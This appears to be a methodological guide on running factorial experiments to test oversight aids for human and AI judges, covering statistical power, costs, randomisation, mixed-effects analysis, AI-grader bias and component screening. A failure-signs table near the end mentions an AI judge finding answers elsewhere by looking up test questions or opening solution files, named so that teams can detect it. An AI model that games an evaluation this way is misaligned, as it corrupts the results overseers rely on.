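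A successful test of one aid is still a poor guide to the size of the next experiment. Suppose a team showed that a critique helps by comparing two groups of 50 judgments. The team now wants to test whether a search tool makes the critique redundant, with the same power. It needs 400 judgments in total if search removes all of the critique's benefit, and 800 if search removes only 70% of it, as the statistics blog Data Colada points out.

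Power calculators that use Yates's halved scale can make an interaction look as easy to detect as a main effect, because the two have the same standard error on that scale. Such a calculator gives 2,600 judgments as enough for a "5-point interaction", which is a 10-point interaction when written as a difference of differences.

### Judges who assess several outputs

Judges usually assess more than one output, and some are consistently better than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from these lasting differences between judges. If each judge assesses m outputs, the number of judgments needed for a main effect changes roughly as follows:

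- **Each judge uses one package throughout:** multiply by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.
- **Each judge has every aid on half the time:** multiply by 1 − ρ.

With eight outputs per judge and ρ = 0.1, the 2,600 judgments become about 4,400 if each judge always has the aid on or always has it off, and about 2,300 if each judge has it on half the time. With 28 outputs per judge, the first figure rises to 9,600, while the second doesn't change. Switching the aid within each judge helps because a good judge raises the averages with and without the aid by the same amount, so the judge's skill cancels out of the difference between them. Skill also cancels out of an interaction between two aids if each judge sees all four combinations equally often, or if one aid stays the same for each judge while the other is on half the time.

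This cancelling fails if some judges gain more from an aid than others. Suppose 26 judges assess 100 outputs each, and the benefit of a critique varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points. This adds 10² ÷ 26, or 3.8, to the variance of the main effect, which would otherwise be about 2.9. With 325 judges assessing eight outputs each, it adds only 0.3. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a paper on psychology experiments, likewise concludes that adding people gives the greatest power.

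### Questions that many judges share

The same problem arises with questions. Kim and colleagues used only twelve, so each had about 205 judgments. If an explanation's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, using twelve questions contributes a standard error of 2.9 points, however many people take part. Detecting a 5-point main effect with 80% power would then take at least 32 questions, even with unlimited people.

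Their statistical model allows questions to differ in difficulty but not in how much an explanation helps, so the results are better evidence about those twelve questions than about difficult factual questions in general. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, warn that conventional power calculations leave out variation between materials, and provide methods that include variation between both people and materials.

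Questions can also come in related groups, such as several claims from one AI-written report. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score three times as large, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. Comparing two packages on the same questions would lose less precision, because some of the shared difficulty cancels out.

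Tracking individual raters can change the recommended design a lot. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated evaluations with different numbers of raters per item. When the simulation accounted for each rater's behavior across items, the best number of raters per item for one dataset rose from 40 to 100. Assigning each batch of items to a different group of raters also increased the budget needed, because each group introduced its own variation.

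Simulation is probably the easiest way to work out how many judgments are needed. The team runs a small pilot to estimate how much judges and questions vary, simulates many experiments with those values, and counts how often the analysis detects the effect. Kim and colleagues used a power analysis of pilot data to set their minimum of 300 people. A pilot with few questions will give only a rough idea of how much an aid's effect varies from question to question, so the team should also run simulations that assume more variation.

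### When one judge should use several packages

Having each judge use several packages also spreads the fixed cost of recruiting and instructing that judge over more judgments. Kim and colleagues paid each person $3.75 for eight judgments, or about $0.47 each. The median session lasted 15.3 minutes, with about 9.4 minutes spent on the eight questions and about six on the instructions and final questionnaire. At the same hourly rate, asking each person only one question would have cost about $1.75 per judgment.

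Some aids, though, still affect how a judge works after they are removed. A judge who has read twenty critiques may start looking for the same faults without one, which makes the critiques look less useful than they are. Jain and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by giving each display to a separate group of workers. This made the comparison less precise, because each worker's skill affected the results for only one display.

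A compromise is to vary aids with lasting effects between judges, and aids whose effects are easily reversed within judges. For example, half the judges could have critiques throughout, while everyone sees confidence scores on half the outputs. This makes the estimate of the critique's main effect less precise, but differences in general skill still cancel out of the interaction, because the analyst estimates what the confidence score adds for each judge and then compares those estimates between the two groups. Only differences in how much judges gain from the confidence score remain. This design is a good choice when the interaction matters more than the critique's average effect.

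### The price of a cell

The cost of an experiment is roughly:

- cells × set-up cost per cell + judgments × price per judgment

Set-up includes preparing the materials, writing instructions and checking that the combination works. With five aids, a full factorial has 32 cells, the half fraction has 16 and an add-one test has six. The full factorial and the half fraction each need 2,600 judgments to detect a 5-point main effect. If its cells are equally large, the add-one test needs three times as many, 7,800, to estimate each aid's effect with the same precision.

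At $0.47 a judgment, the extra 5,200 judgments cost $2,444. The full factorial has 26 more cells than the add-one test, so it is cheaper than that test if each extra cell costs less than $94 to set up. The half fraction has ten more cells than the add-one test, so its limit is $244. If staff time costs $60 an hour, these limits allow about an hour and a half and four hours of work per extra cell, respectively.

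| Set-up cost per cell | Full factorial | Half fraction | Add-one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1,382 | $1,302 | $3,696 |
| $50 | $2,822 | $2,022 | $3,966 |
| $150 | $6,022 | $3,622 | $4,566 |
| $300 | $10,822 | $6,022 | $5,466 |

Giving the add-one test a larger baseline group reduces the number of judgments it needs to about 6,800 and lowers the two limits to about $76 and $198. The limits rise with the precision required. To detect a 2.5-point effect, every design needs four times as many judgments, and a full factorial is then worth running if each extra cell costs less than about $376.

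The comparison leaves out most of what a team gains from the factorial. An add-one test can't estimate interactions at any price, while either factorial design can estimate all ten pairs from the same judgments. Estimating 5-point interactions would take 10,500 judgments, or about $4,900 plus set-up. (The add-one test still has the advantage if the team needs each aid's effect on an unaided judge.)

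### What people and AI judges cost

The cost of a human judgment depends mainly on how long it takes. Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people for 800 hours of fact-checking and got 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question. The table uses Kim and colleagues' rate of $14.70 an hour for all three tasks, although freelancers with specialist knowledge would probably cost much more.

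The prices of AI judges come from the article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), which lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. The table assumes that a judge reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500.

| Judge and task | Price per judgment | 2,600 judgments | 10,500 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
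| Person, quiz question | $0.47 | $1,200 | $4,900 |
| Person, fact-checking a sentence | $0.58 | $1,500 | $6,100 |
| Person, researching a hard question | $4.90 | $12,700 | $51,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.11 | $290 | $1,200 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.0007 | $2 | $7 |

AI judges can be expensive. If Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, a judgment would cost $0.45, almost as much as Kim and colleagues paid a person. Grading can cost more than doing the work. PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $8,000 to run with OpenAI's o1 as the agent. Grading the results costs $1,320 with the smaller o3-mini as the judge, but about $16,600 with o1.

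Cheap judgments weaken the financial argument for a factorial. At $0.0007 each, the 5,200 judgments that the full factorial saves over an add-one test are worth less than $4, so the factorial is cheaper overall only if each extra cell costs under 14 cents to set up. But at that price per judgment, the total cost is so low that it is hardly a reason to avoid the full design. For a team with inexpensive AI judges, the better reason to choose a factorial is that it can reveal interactions.

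Producing the outputs can cost far more than judging them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents on shared tests, reports an average of $13 per evaluation on its cheapest benchmark. The project skipped one model on another benchmark because the evaluation would have cost about $20,000. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 per run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass with recent models costs several hundred dollars, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that some models cost thousands.

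A team can usually reuse the same outputs in every cell instead of paying for new ones. At $1.84 per run, 500 outputs cost $920, while producing a new set for each of the sixteen cells in a four-aid factorial would cost $14,720. Critiques and confidence scores can also be reused because they don't depend on the judge. An aid that responds to the judge, such as a consultant who answers questions, has to run again for every judgment and may be the largest item in the budget.

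### What cheap judgments can't buy

Using the same outputs in every cell also improves precision. If an AI judge's scores on the same question in different cells have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of a comparison between cells is half what it would be with different questions. (Miller puts the reduction at one third in such an example, but the paper's formula gives one half.) Detecting a 5-point interaction then takes about 5,250 judgments instead of 10,500, provided the interaction doesn't vary much between questions.

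Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly is less useful than adding new questions. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller shows that four answers per question halve the variance of an average score, while four times as many questions would cut it by three quarters. Unlimited repeats would remove only two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, because this can change the average score and increase the variation between questions.

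*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between AI judges adds an error that no number of extra questions can reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the same argument about prompts and temperature. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

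These findings mostly concern the score of a single AI system, and comparing packages avoids part of the problem. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in how generously AI judges scored accounted for more than 94% of the variance of one benchmark's scores under its default settings. If the same judge scores every cell, any constant generosity cancels out when cells are compared. Using the same judge doesn't remove differences in how much judges benefit from an aid, which Carro and colleagues' results suggest can be large. A million judgments from one AI model can therefore show very precisely whether debate helps that model, but they give little evidence about whether it helps others.

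A team that wants conclusions about AI judges in general should divide its budget among several models. Suppose the benefit of debate varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average benefit is then at least 5 points with four models and at least 2.5 with 16. If the team already knows which model it will use, it can test that model alone and ignore this source of uncertainty.

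### When a fraction saves money

Collins, Dziak and Li argue in *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* that choosing a design is a resource management problem. They ask investigators to weigh each design's scientific value against its cost, considering the price of participants, the price of conditions and which effects the design would alias. On this view, neither a full factorial nor the design with the fewest cells is automatically the best.

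With five aids, the half fraction needs sixteen fewer set-ups but just as many judgments. If software can switch each aid on and off and a cell costs $5 to check, the half fraction saves $80, which is little compensation for losing half the combinations. If every cell needs a separate group of judges, and training each group costs $500, it saves $8,000.

Halving the number of cells loses more information with four aids than with five. The sixteen-cell design for five aids can still estimate every pairwise interaction separately if interactions among three or more aids are negligible, so even a moderate saving may justify it. The eight-cell design for four aids saves only eight set-ups and merges the six pairwise interactions into three sums. It is a poor choice for a team that mainly wants to know which aids overlap, unless the team has good reason to think that one interaction in each sum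 is close to zero.

A team can save more by halving the judgments along with the cells, but the standard errors then rise by 41%. It could also halve the judgments in the full factorial and save the same amount on them. The claim that a fraction needs "half the sample" therefore combines two decisions, to run fewer cells and to collect fewer judgments, and only the first is specific to the fraction.

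Sometimes the number of groups, rather than money, limits the experiment. A company might have 40 review teams and need everyone in a team to use the same package of aids. If each team makes 65 judgments and 5% of the variation in scores lies between teams, the 2,600 judgments provide only about as much information as 620 independent ones. Dziak, Nahum-Shani and Collins (2012), in *Multilevel factorial experiments*, simulated experiments on grouped participants and concluded that factorials, including fractional ones, are feasible for screening. With 40 teams, the company can still estimate each aid's main effect by comparing about 20 teams with 20 others, but a full design with 32 packages leaves most packages with a single team. A half fraction uses 16 packages and assigns two or three teams to each, so the company can see how much teams with the same package differ.

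## Running the test and analysing the results

Once a team has chosen its cells and worked out how many judgments it can collect, it should decide at random which judge sees which question with which aids, within limits that keep the cells comparable.

### Assigning judges and questions

Assigning questions to cells needs as much care as assigning judges. Suppose each cell of a 2×2 design has its own ten questions, and accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. The choice of questions then adds a standard error of 6.3 points to each cell's average and 12.6 points to the interaction, however many judges take part. Using every question in every cell removes this error, except for any part that arises because the aids help more on some questions than others.

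An AI judge can assess the same question in every cell, because each judgment can start from a blank context. Human judges remember questions, so the team has to rotate the questions across cells. With eight cells, the team needs eight questions of similar difficulty. The first judge sees question 1 in cell 1, question 2 in cell 2 and so on. The second judge sees question 1 in cell 2, question 2 in cell 3 and so on, with question 8 in cell 1. After eight judges, every question and every judge has been in each cell once. The team randomises which judge gets which set of pairings and the order in which each judge sees the questions.

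A small pilot with unaided judges shows which questions are similarly difficult. Each group of eight should also contain only right AI answers or only wrong ones, because an aid can have opposite effects on the two.

Krishnamachari recommends shuffling the order of runs so that changes over time aren't mistaken for effects of the treatment. The advice applies to AI judges too. Providers may change how they serve a model in ways that alter its behaviour, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

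### When one judge uses several packages

People who use several packages get better with practice, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did, and they may also carry habits from one package to the next. Varying the order spreads both effects over the packages. With four packages, four orders are enough for each package to appear once in every position and to follow each of the others exactly once:

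| Group of judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither aid | Critique | Both | Search |
| 2 | Critique | Search | Neither aid | Both |
| 3 | Search | Both | Critique | Neither aid |
| 4 | Both | Neither aid | Search | Critique |

This balances practice but doesn't fully cancel carry-over. Packages without a critique come straight after one with a critique in half of their appearances, compared with a quarter for packages with a critique. If reading critiques makes judges 4 points more accurate in the next block, the estimate of the critique's effect will be 1 point too low.

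The team can use the same table to test for carry-over by comparing judges' scores in no-critique blocks that followed a block with a critique against those that followed a block without one. A few unscored questions after each switch may reduce carry-over. If it is severe, the team can analyse only the first block, which has no earlier block to affect it, but this uses only a quarter of the data and at least doubles the standard errors.

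### Checking that an aid could help, and that judges used it

Some aids are too poor to help any judge, and this can be checked before the main experiment. In *CAFE*, a software framework for factorial tests of AI systems, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) first measured how much of the evidence needed for each question appeared in their search results. The top two results contained 76% of it and the top twelve contained 97%, so a component that picked the best two of the twelve had room to help. The equivalent check for critiques is to count how often they identify the real fault in a wrong answer. If they do so one time in ten, a large experiment will mostly confirm that the critiques are bad.

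During the test, logs should record clicks, searches and time spent on each aid. Suppose one judge in five opens the search tool, and those who do become 20 points more accurate. Providing the tool then raises average accuracy by only 4 points. The decision whether to provide the tool as it stands should rest on the 4-point gain, but getting more judges to open it might be worthwhile, given the 20-point gain among those who do.

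The main analysis should compare judges by the package they received, whether or not they used it. Comparing judges who opened the tool with those who didn't would undo the randomisation. If having the tool makes no difference to judges who never open it, dividing the 4 points by the share who did (0.2) gives a fair estimate of the effect on users. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI help for beginners, reports results both for all participants and for a "per-protocol" set, those who followed the trial's rules. Reporting both is good practice as long as the team states beforehand which is the main analysis.

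### Rules to fix in advance

A factorial experiment gives an analyst many ways to find something interesting, so the team should write down its rules before it sees the results:

- **The planned tests.** These are the main outcome, its scale, and the few main effects and interactions on which the decision depends.
- **Exclusions.** A rule should not depend on anything an aid can change. If a confidence score makes judges faster, dropping all judgments made in under ten seconds will remove more of them from the cells with a score.
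- **Unusable verdicts.** Long packages may lead an AI judge to give more verdicts that the software can't read. Counting these as errors and leaving them out can give different winners.
- **When to stop.** Checking for significance after each fifth of the data and stopping at the first success raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

The International Network's guide goes further and recommends drafting the results report before testing begins. It also warns against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final results. It suggests starting with 70–80% of questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For a factorial test the reverse split is usually better, because a handful of questions can reveal a confusing display, while detecting an interaction requires as many as the team can find.

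### The statistical model

When each judgment is right or wrong, the standard analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression. "Mixed" means that it combines effects the team wants to measure, such as those of the aids, with random variation between judges and between questions. For a critique (A), a search tool (B) and a confidence score (C), the model is:

- log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃C + b₁₂AB + b₁₃AC + b₂₃BC + u + v

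P is the probability that a particular judge is right about a particular question, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. The terms on the right are:

- **b₀, the intercept:** the log-odds for an average judge and question when A, B and C are all zero.
- **b₁, b₂ and b₃:** the effects of the three aids.
- **b₁₂, b₁₃ and b₂₃:** the interactions, with b₁₂ for the critique and the search tool, and so on.
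- **u, the random effect for the judge:** how much better or worse this judge is than average. The model assumes that these differences follow a bell curve and estimates its width. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a judge one standard deviation above average is right 79% of the time where an average judge is right 70% of the time.
- **v, the random effect for the question:** the same for how easy the question is.

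The meaning of the coefficients depends on how the analyst codes the aids. The two common choices are 0 for off and 1 for on, or −1 for off and +1 for on. The table shows both codings for the invented example in which a critique and a search tool duplicate each other, so that judges get 60% right with neither and 75% with one or both.

| Coefficient | 0/1 coding | −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.41 | 0.93 |
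| Critique | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Search | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Critique × search | −0.69 | −0.17 |

Both versions predict the same accuracy in every cell. With 0/1 coding, 0.69 is the simple effect of a critique on judges who have no search tool, which means the critique doubles their odds of being right. With −1/+1 coding, the intercept is the average of the four cells and the critique's coefficient is half its main effect, as Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) explain for a similar model in *Skewed Score*. The main effect is therefore 0.35. Multiplying the interaction coefficient by four gives the −0.69 difference between the critique's two simple effects.

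For a factorial, −1/+1 coding is usually better because, in a balanced design, it keeps the estimates largely independent of one another. With 0/1 coding, each aid's coefficient describes its effect when all the other aids are off, which may be a combination nobody will use. With either coding, the report should also give the predicted percentage right in each cell, since readers can check those without knowing the coding.

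Like Kim and colleagues' model, this one assumes that an aid helps equally on every question. If the team wants to draw conclusions about new questions, it should let the aids' effects vary between questions, and between judges too if the judges will also be new. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

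The statistical model should usually include whether the AI system's answer is right as another factor. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people working alone, people with AI advice, and a method that combines independent human and AI decisions. Its model includes an interaction between the type of assistance and whether the AI was right. In a test of oversight aids, an interaction like this shows which packages cause over-reliance.

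### A worked case with a dummy component

Lukassen and colleagues tested their framework on a system that answers questions by combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. As in Liu's study, the components help an AI system produce answers. They varied three factors:

- **Search:** none, the two best matches, or two passages that an AI model picked from the twelve best matches.
- **Model:** Gemma 3 4B, gpt-oss-20B or gpt-oss-120B, from smallest to largest.
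- **A dummy component:** on or off, with no effect on the answer either way.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Each answered the same 50 questions, for a total of 900 answers. A separate AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). The table gives average scores across the dummy's two settings.

| Search | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
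|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Two best matches | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Two picked from twelve | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| Gain from top row to bottom | +1.23 | +0.98 | +0.65 |

Search helped the small model most, and the interaction between search and model was significant (p = .002). If the gains had been additive, the large model with the best search would have scored 2.36, above the scale's maximum of 2.

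How much the models differ in their gain from search depends on the scale. Without search, the small model was 1.64 points short of a perfect score and the large one 0.87 points short. The best search removed three quarters of the shortfall for both, but in log-odds the small model still gained more (about 5.1 against 3.1). Lukassen and colleagues' explanation is that even a small model can find the answer in the evidence when it has it, but otherwise has to rely on its own weaker knowledge.

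The dummy component, which could have no real effect, appeared to change the average score by 0.02 points, but the difference was not significant (p = .68). A team testing oversight aids can include a dummy with little extra work by attaching a random label to each judgment and analysing it like an aid. A significant effect of the label would suggest a fault in the analysis or bad luck. A single non-significant result is only weak evidence that the analysis is sound, because an analysis with a 20% false-alarm rate would still pass this check four times out of five.

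Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the 900 scores at random among the answers 500 times, so that no factor could have a real effect. The analysis flagged factors as significant 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. This is good evidence that the basic calculation works, but real scores on the same question tend to resemble each other, and shuffling all the scores together removes that resemblance. An analysis can handle independent scores correctly and still mishandle related ones. Shuffling scores only within each question would be a stricter test because it would preserve differences in difficulty between questions.

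The software also printed a warning that it couldn't estimate the random effect for questions in the linear model, so it dropped that term and used an ordinary analysis of variance. The output included advice to treat p-values as unstable and rely more on effect sizes. Both p-values above come from this fallback analysis. The main findings don't depend on it, because the gain from search is very large and the interaction also appeared in a separate model for ordered scores. The explanation given in the output is that scores varied very little between questions. That is surprising for questions of this kind, so a team that gets this warning should check the scores for each question before accepting the explanation.

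Each configuration answered each question only once, so we can't distinguish an unlucky answer from a question that suits a particular configuration badly. When Lukassen and colleagues split the questions into random halves, the 18 configurations ranked very similarly in both (a correlation of 0.91). Much of that similarity must come from the wide gap between configurations with and without search. The best four scored between 1.74 and 1.78, and the study doesn't show which of them is really best.

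### Testing many effects at once

Five aids have five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. Testing each at the 5% level would give the team a 54% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the effects were real. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With fifteen tests, each p-value has to be below .0033, and keeping 80% power takes about 80% more judgments. If the team names three tests in advance, corrects only for those and labels the rest exploratory, it needs only a third more judgments. The interaction in the CAFE study is still significant after correction, because its p-value of .0024 multiplied by the six effects in that analysis is .014.

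Partial pooling takes a different approach. It treats the interactions as a group and pulls each estimate towards the group's average, by more if the estimate is imprecise. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula:

- pooled estimate = m + [t² ÷ (t² + s²)] × (raw estimate − m)

Here m is the group's average, t is the standard deviation of the true effects around it, and s is the standard error of the raw estimate. Suppose a group of ten interactions has m = −2 points and t = 3 points, and one of them has a raw estimate of −10 points with s = 4 points. Its pooled estimate is −2 + (9 ÷ 25) × (−8), or about −4.9 points. An extreme result from a noisy experiment is usually partly luck, and pooling corrects for this. But pooling can also shrink a real exception too much, so a team that expects one pair of aids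 to behave quite differently from the others should leave that pair out of the group.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply partial pooling to AI evaluations in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary because a single model estimates everything together. However, the protection against false alarms comes from the pooling, not from using a single model. Fifteen coefficients estimated in one regression without pooling raise false alarms about as often as fifteen separate tests.

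Luettgau and colleagues' framework also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task tending to give the same result. In 11,650 attempts at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for AI agents, most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%. An ordinary logistic model overstates how much information ten attempts at one task provide, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and fitted the data better. If a team puts each question to an AI judge ten times, the judgments will probably cluster by question in the same way.

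*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this kind of pooled model with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results. With the pooled model, estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an AI agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The pooled model takes more work, because the analyst has to choose starting assumptions and check that the fitting procedure has settled. Luettgau and colleagues recommend running the procedure four times from different starting points and confirming that the results agree.

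Their rule for declaring two systems equal is less convincing. They treat performance as equivalent if the narrower of two uncertainty intervals lies inside the wider one, but a very small sample gives an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. Dubois and colleagues describe a better method, in which the team first decides which effects are too small to matter and concludes that there is no important effect only if the whole interval falls within that range. One conventional range is ±0.18 in log-odds, or about 4 percentage points for judges who are right 70% of the time. Few of the experiments on oversight aids could rule out interactions larger than that.

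### When an AI model does the grading

Some tests have no answer key, for instance when judges explain in writing what is wrong with a piece of code. The team may then use an AI model as a grader to decide whether each judgment was right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the grader's mistakes change the result. If a share θ of judgments is truly right, and the grader recognises a share q₁ of right judgments and q₀ of wrong ones, the share it marks as right is:

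- θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Grader errors shrink every measured difference between cells by the factor q₁ + q₀ − 1. If the grader recognises 90% of right judgments (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of wrong ones (q₀ = 0.7), the factor is 0.6, so a true effect of 10 points is measured as 6. Interactions in percentage points shrink by the same factor, and detecting any of these effects takes about 2.8 times as many judgments as with an error-free grader.

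A grader error rate that differs between cells is more dangerous, because it can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with or without a critique, but write more persuasively with one. If the grader recognises 95% of right judgments in both cells, but recognises 90% of wrong judgments made without a critique and only 70% of those made with one, the critique will appear to raise accuracy by 6 percentage points.

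Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a difference in q₁ + q₀ − 1 for an AI model that graded two systems' answers to biology questions. The value was 0.09 for one system, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler also describes a comparison in which correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates gave a confident answer in the wrong direction.

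The remedy is to have people grade a random sample from every cell without knowing which aids the judge had. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted AI models' ratings by 12 to 13 points, so the judge's aids should be hidden from the AI grader too. Dubois and colleagues recommend adding the grader to the statistical model, where an interaction between grader and aid shows whether the AI grader favours judgments made with that aid.

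Two experts rescored 61 answers in the CAFE study and agreed closely with the AI grader (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95 for one and 0.89 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests the grader is reliable in general, but the experts rescored only three or four answers per configuration, too few to detect whether the grader favours a particular configuration.

A full correction requires many human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 points for a single score takes about 200, even with unlimited AI grading. Sixteen cells would need 3,200 labels, more than the 2,600 judgments needed to detect a 5-point main effect. More AI grading doesn't solve the problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number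 of graded items grew, because they narrowed around a value that was slightly off. It is therefore worth putting a lot of effort into finding questions with known answers.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs, keeping complete logs, and reading transcripts of failed or odd cases, because averages can hide serious faults. The signs differ by type of failure:

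| What went wrong | How a team can notice |
|---|---|
| The random assignment failed | Judges' accuracy on practice questions, or the questions' difficulty in the pilot, differs between cells by more than chance would explain |
| Judges gave up on a demanding package | Fewer of them finish in those cells |
| One package affected the next | Scores without an aid depend on what the judge used in the previous block |
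| Judges ignored an aid | Clicks are rare, or reading times are the same with and without it |
| One cell had a technical fault | Unreadable verdicts or refusals are concentrated there |
| A provider changed the AI judge | The same control questions give different scores at the start and end |
| An AI judge found the answers elsewhere | Transcripts show it looking up the test questions or opening solution files |
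| The analysis treated related judgments as independent | Standard errors grow sharply when the analyst first averages the scores for each judge or question |
| The model was too complicated for the data | The software prints a warning, or leaving out one question changes the estimates a lot |
| The AI grader favoured a package | Its agreement with human graders differs between cells |

If a fault affected only one cell, the team can rerun that cell on the same questions, along with part of an unaffected cell to check for drift.

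## Choosing a package: component screening in health research

After a team has estimated how its aids work alone and together, it still has to choose which ones to include in a package. Health researchers face the same choice when they assemble a treatment from several parts, such as medication, counselling and text messages. Many follow the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST), which Linda Collins and colleagues introduced in 2005.

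Collins (2025), in *Twenty years of intervention optimization*, contrasts MOST with the usual practice of assembling a whole treatment and testing it against a control. If that test succeeds, nobody knows which parts were necessary, and if it fails, nobody knows what to fix. MOST puts a factorial trial before the final test. Kaneva, Esteve Alguacil and colleagues (2026), in *Studies Using the Multiphase Optimization Strategy in Digital Mental Health*, describe three phases:

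- **Preparation:** researchers pick candidate components, write down how each should work and try them out on a small scale. They also set an optimization criterion, which states the goal and the limits on resources, such as a clinically significant improvement in no more than ten sessions.
- **Optimization:** they test the components, usually in a factorial trial, and choose a package.
- **Evaluation:** they compare the chosen package with a control in an ordinary randomised trial.

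CADIO's *Optimization Phase* quotes Collins's definition of "optimized" as "the best expected outcome obtainable within key constraints", and adds that this need not be the best treatment imaginable. For oversight aids, the optimized package might be the most accurate one that adds no more than two minutes per output.

### From estimated effects to a package

Collins, Trail and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating individual intervention components*, proposed a procedure for choosing the package, which researchers now call the component screening approach. It works roughly as follows:

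1. Decide how large an effect must be to count as important. Most teams use statistical significance, and some use a minimum size.
2. Sort the components by their main effects into a screened-in set and a screened-out set.
3. Look at every important interaction, and move a component to the other set if the interaction changes the case for it.
4. From the screened-in set, choose the combination that best meets the optimization criterion.

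Suppose a team tests a critique and a search tool, with 1,000 judgments in each cell:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 60% right | 68% right |
| Critique | 70% right | 69% right |

The main effect of the critique is ½ [(70 − 60) + (69 − 68)], or 5.5 points. The main effect of search is ½ [(68 − 60) + (69 − 70)], or 3.5 points. Both are statistically significant, so both aids enter the screened-in set. A team that stopped there would use both aids and get 69%.

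Step 3 reverses the decision about search. The interaction is 69 − 70 − 68 + 60 = −9 points, which is also significant. In a balanced two-by-two design, the effect of an aid when the other is on equals its main effect plus half the interaction. Adding search to a critique therefore has an effect of 3.5 − 4.5 = −1 point, so the critique alone is the better package, and it is cheaper. In general, adding a second aid does harm if the interaction is negative and more than twice as large as that aid's main effect.

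The data don't show that adding search makes judges worse. The 1-point difference between the critique alone and both aids has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the true effect of adding search could be between −5 and +3 points. Detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power would take about 66,000 judgments across those two cells. The team should leave search out because it costs money and there is no sign that it helps judges who already have a critique.

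### Six components for giving up smoking

*Identifying effective intervention components for smoking cessation* (Piper, Fiore and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the best-known MOST trials. At eleven clinics in Wisconsin, the researchers recruited 637 smokers who wanted to quit. They tested six components in 32 of the 64 possible combinations, with about 20 people in each. The table shows the percentage who reported, 16 weeks after their quit date, that they had not smoked in the past seven days.

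| Component | With | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling before the quit date | 38.2 | 30.9 | +7.3 |
| Nicotine patch before the quit date | 36.5 | 32.5 | +4.0 |
| Nicotine gum before the quit date | 36.3 | 32.6 | +3.7 |
| Intensive in-person counselling | 36.3 | 32.8 | +3.5 |
| 16 weeks of medication instead of 8 | 36.2 | 33.0 | +3.2 |
| Intensive phone counselling | 35.6 | 33.4 | +2.2 |

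(For the two kinds of intensive counselling, people "without" it got a short session instead.)

Only counselling before the quit date had a significant main effect. A team that kept only components with significant main effects would have kept one, while a team that kept every component with a positive estimate would have kept all six.

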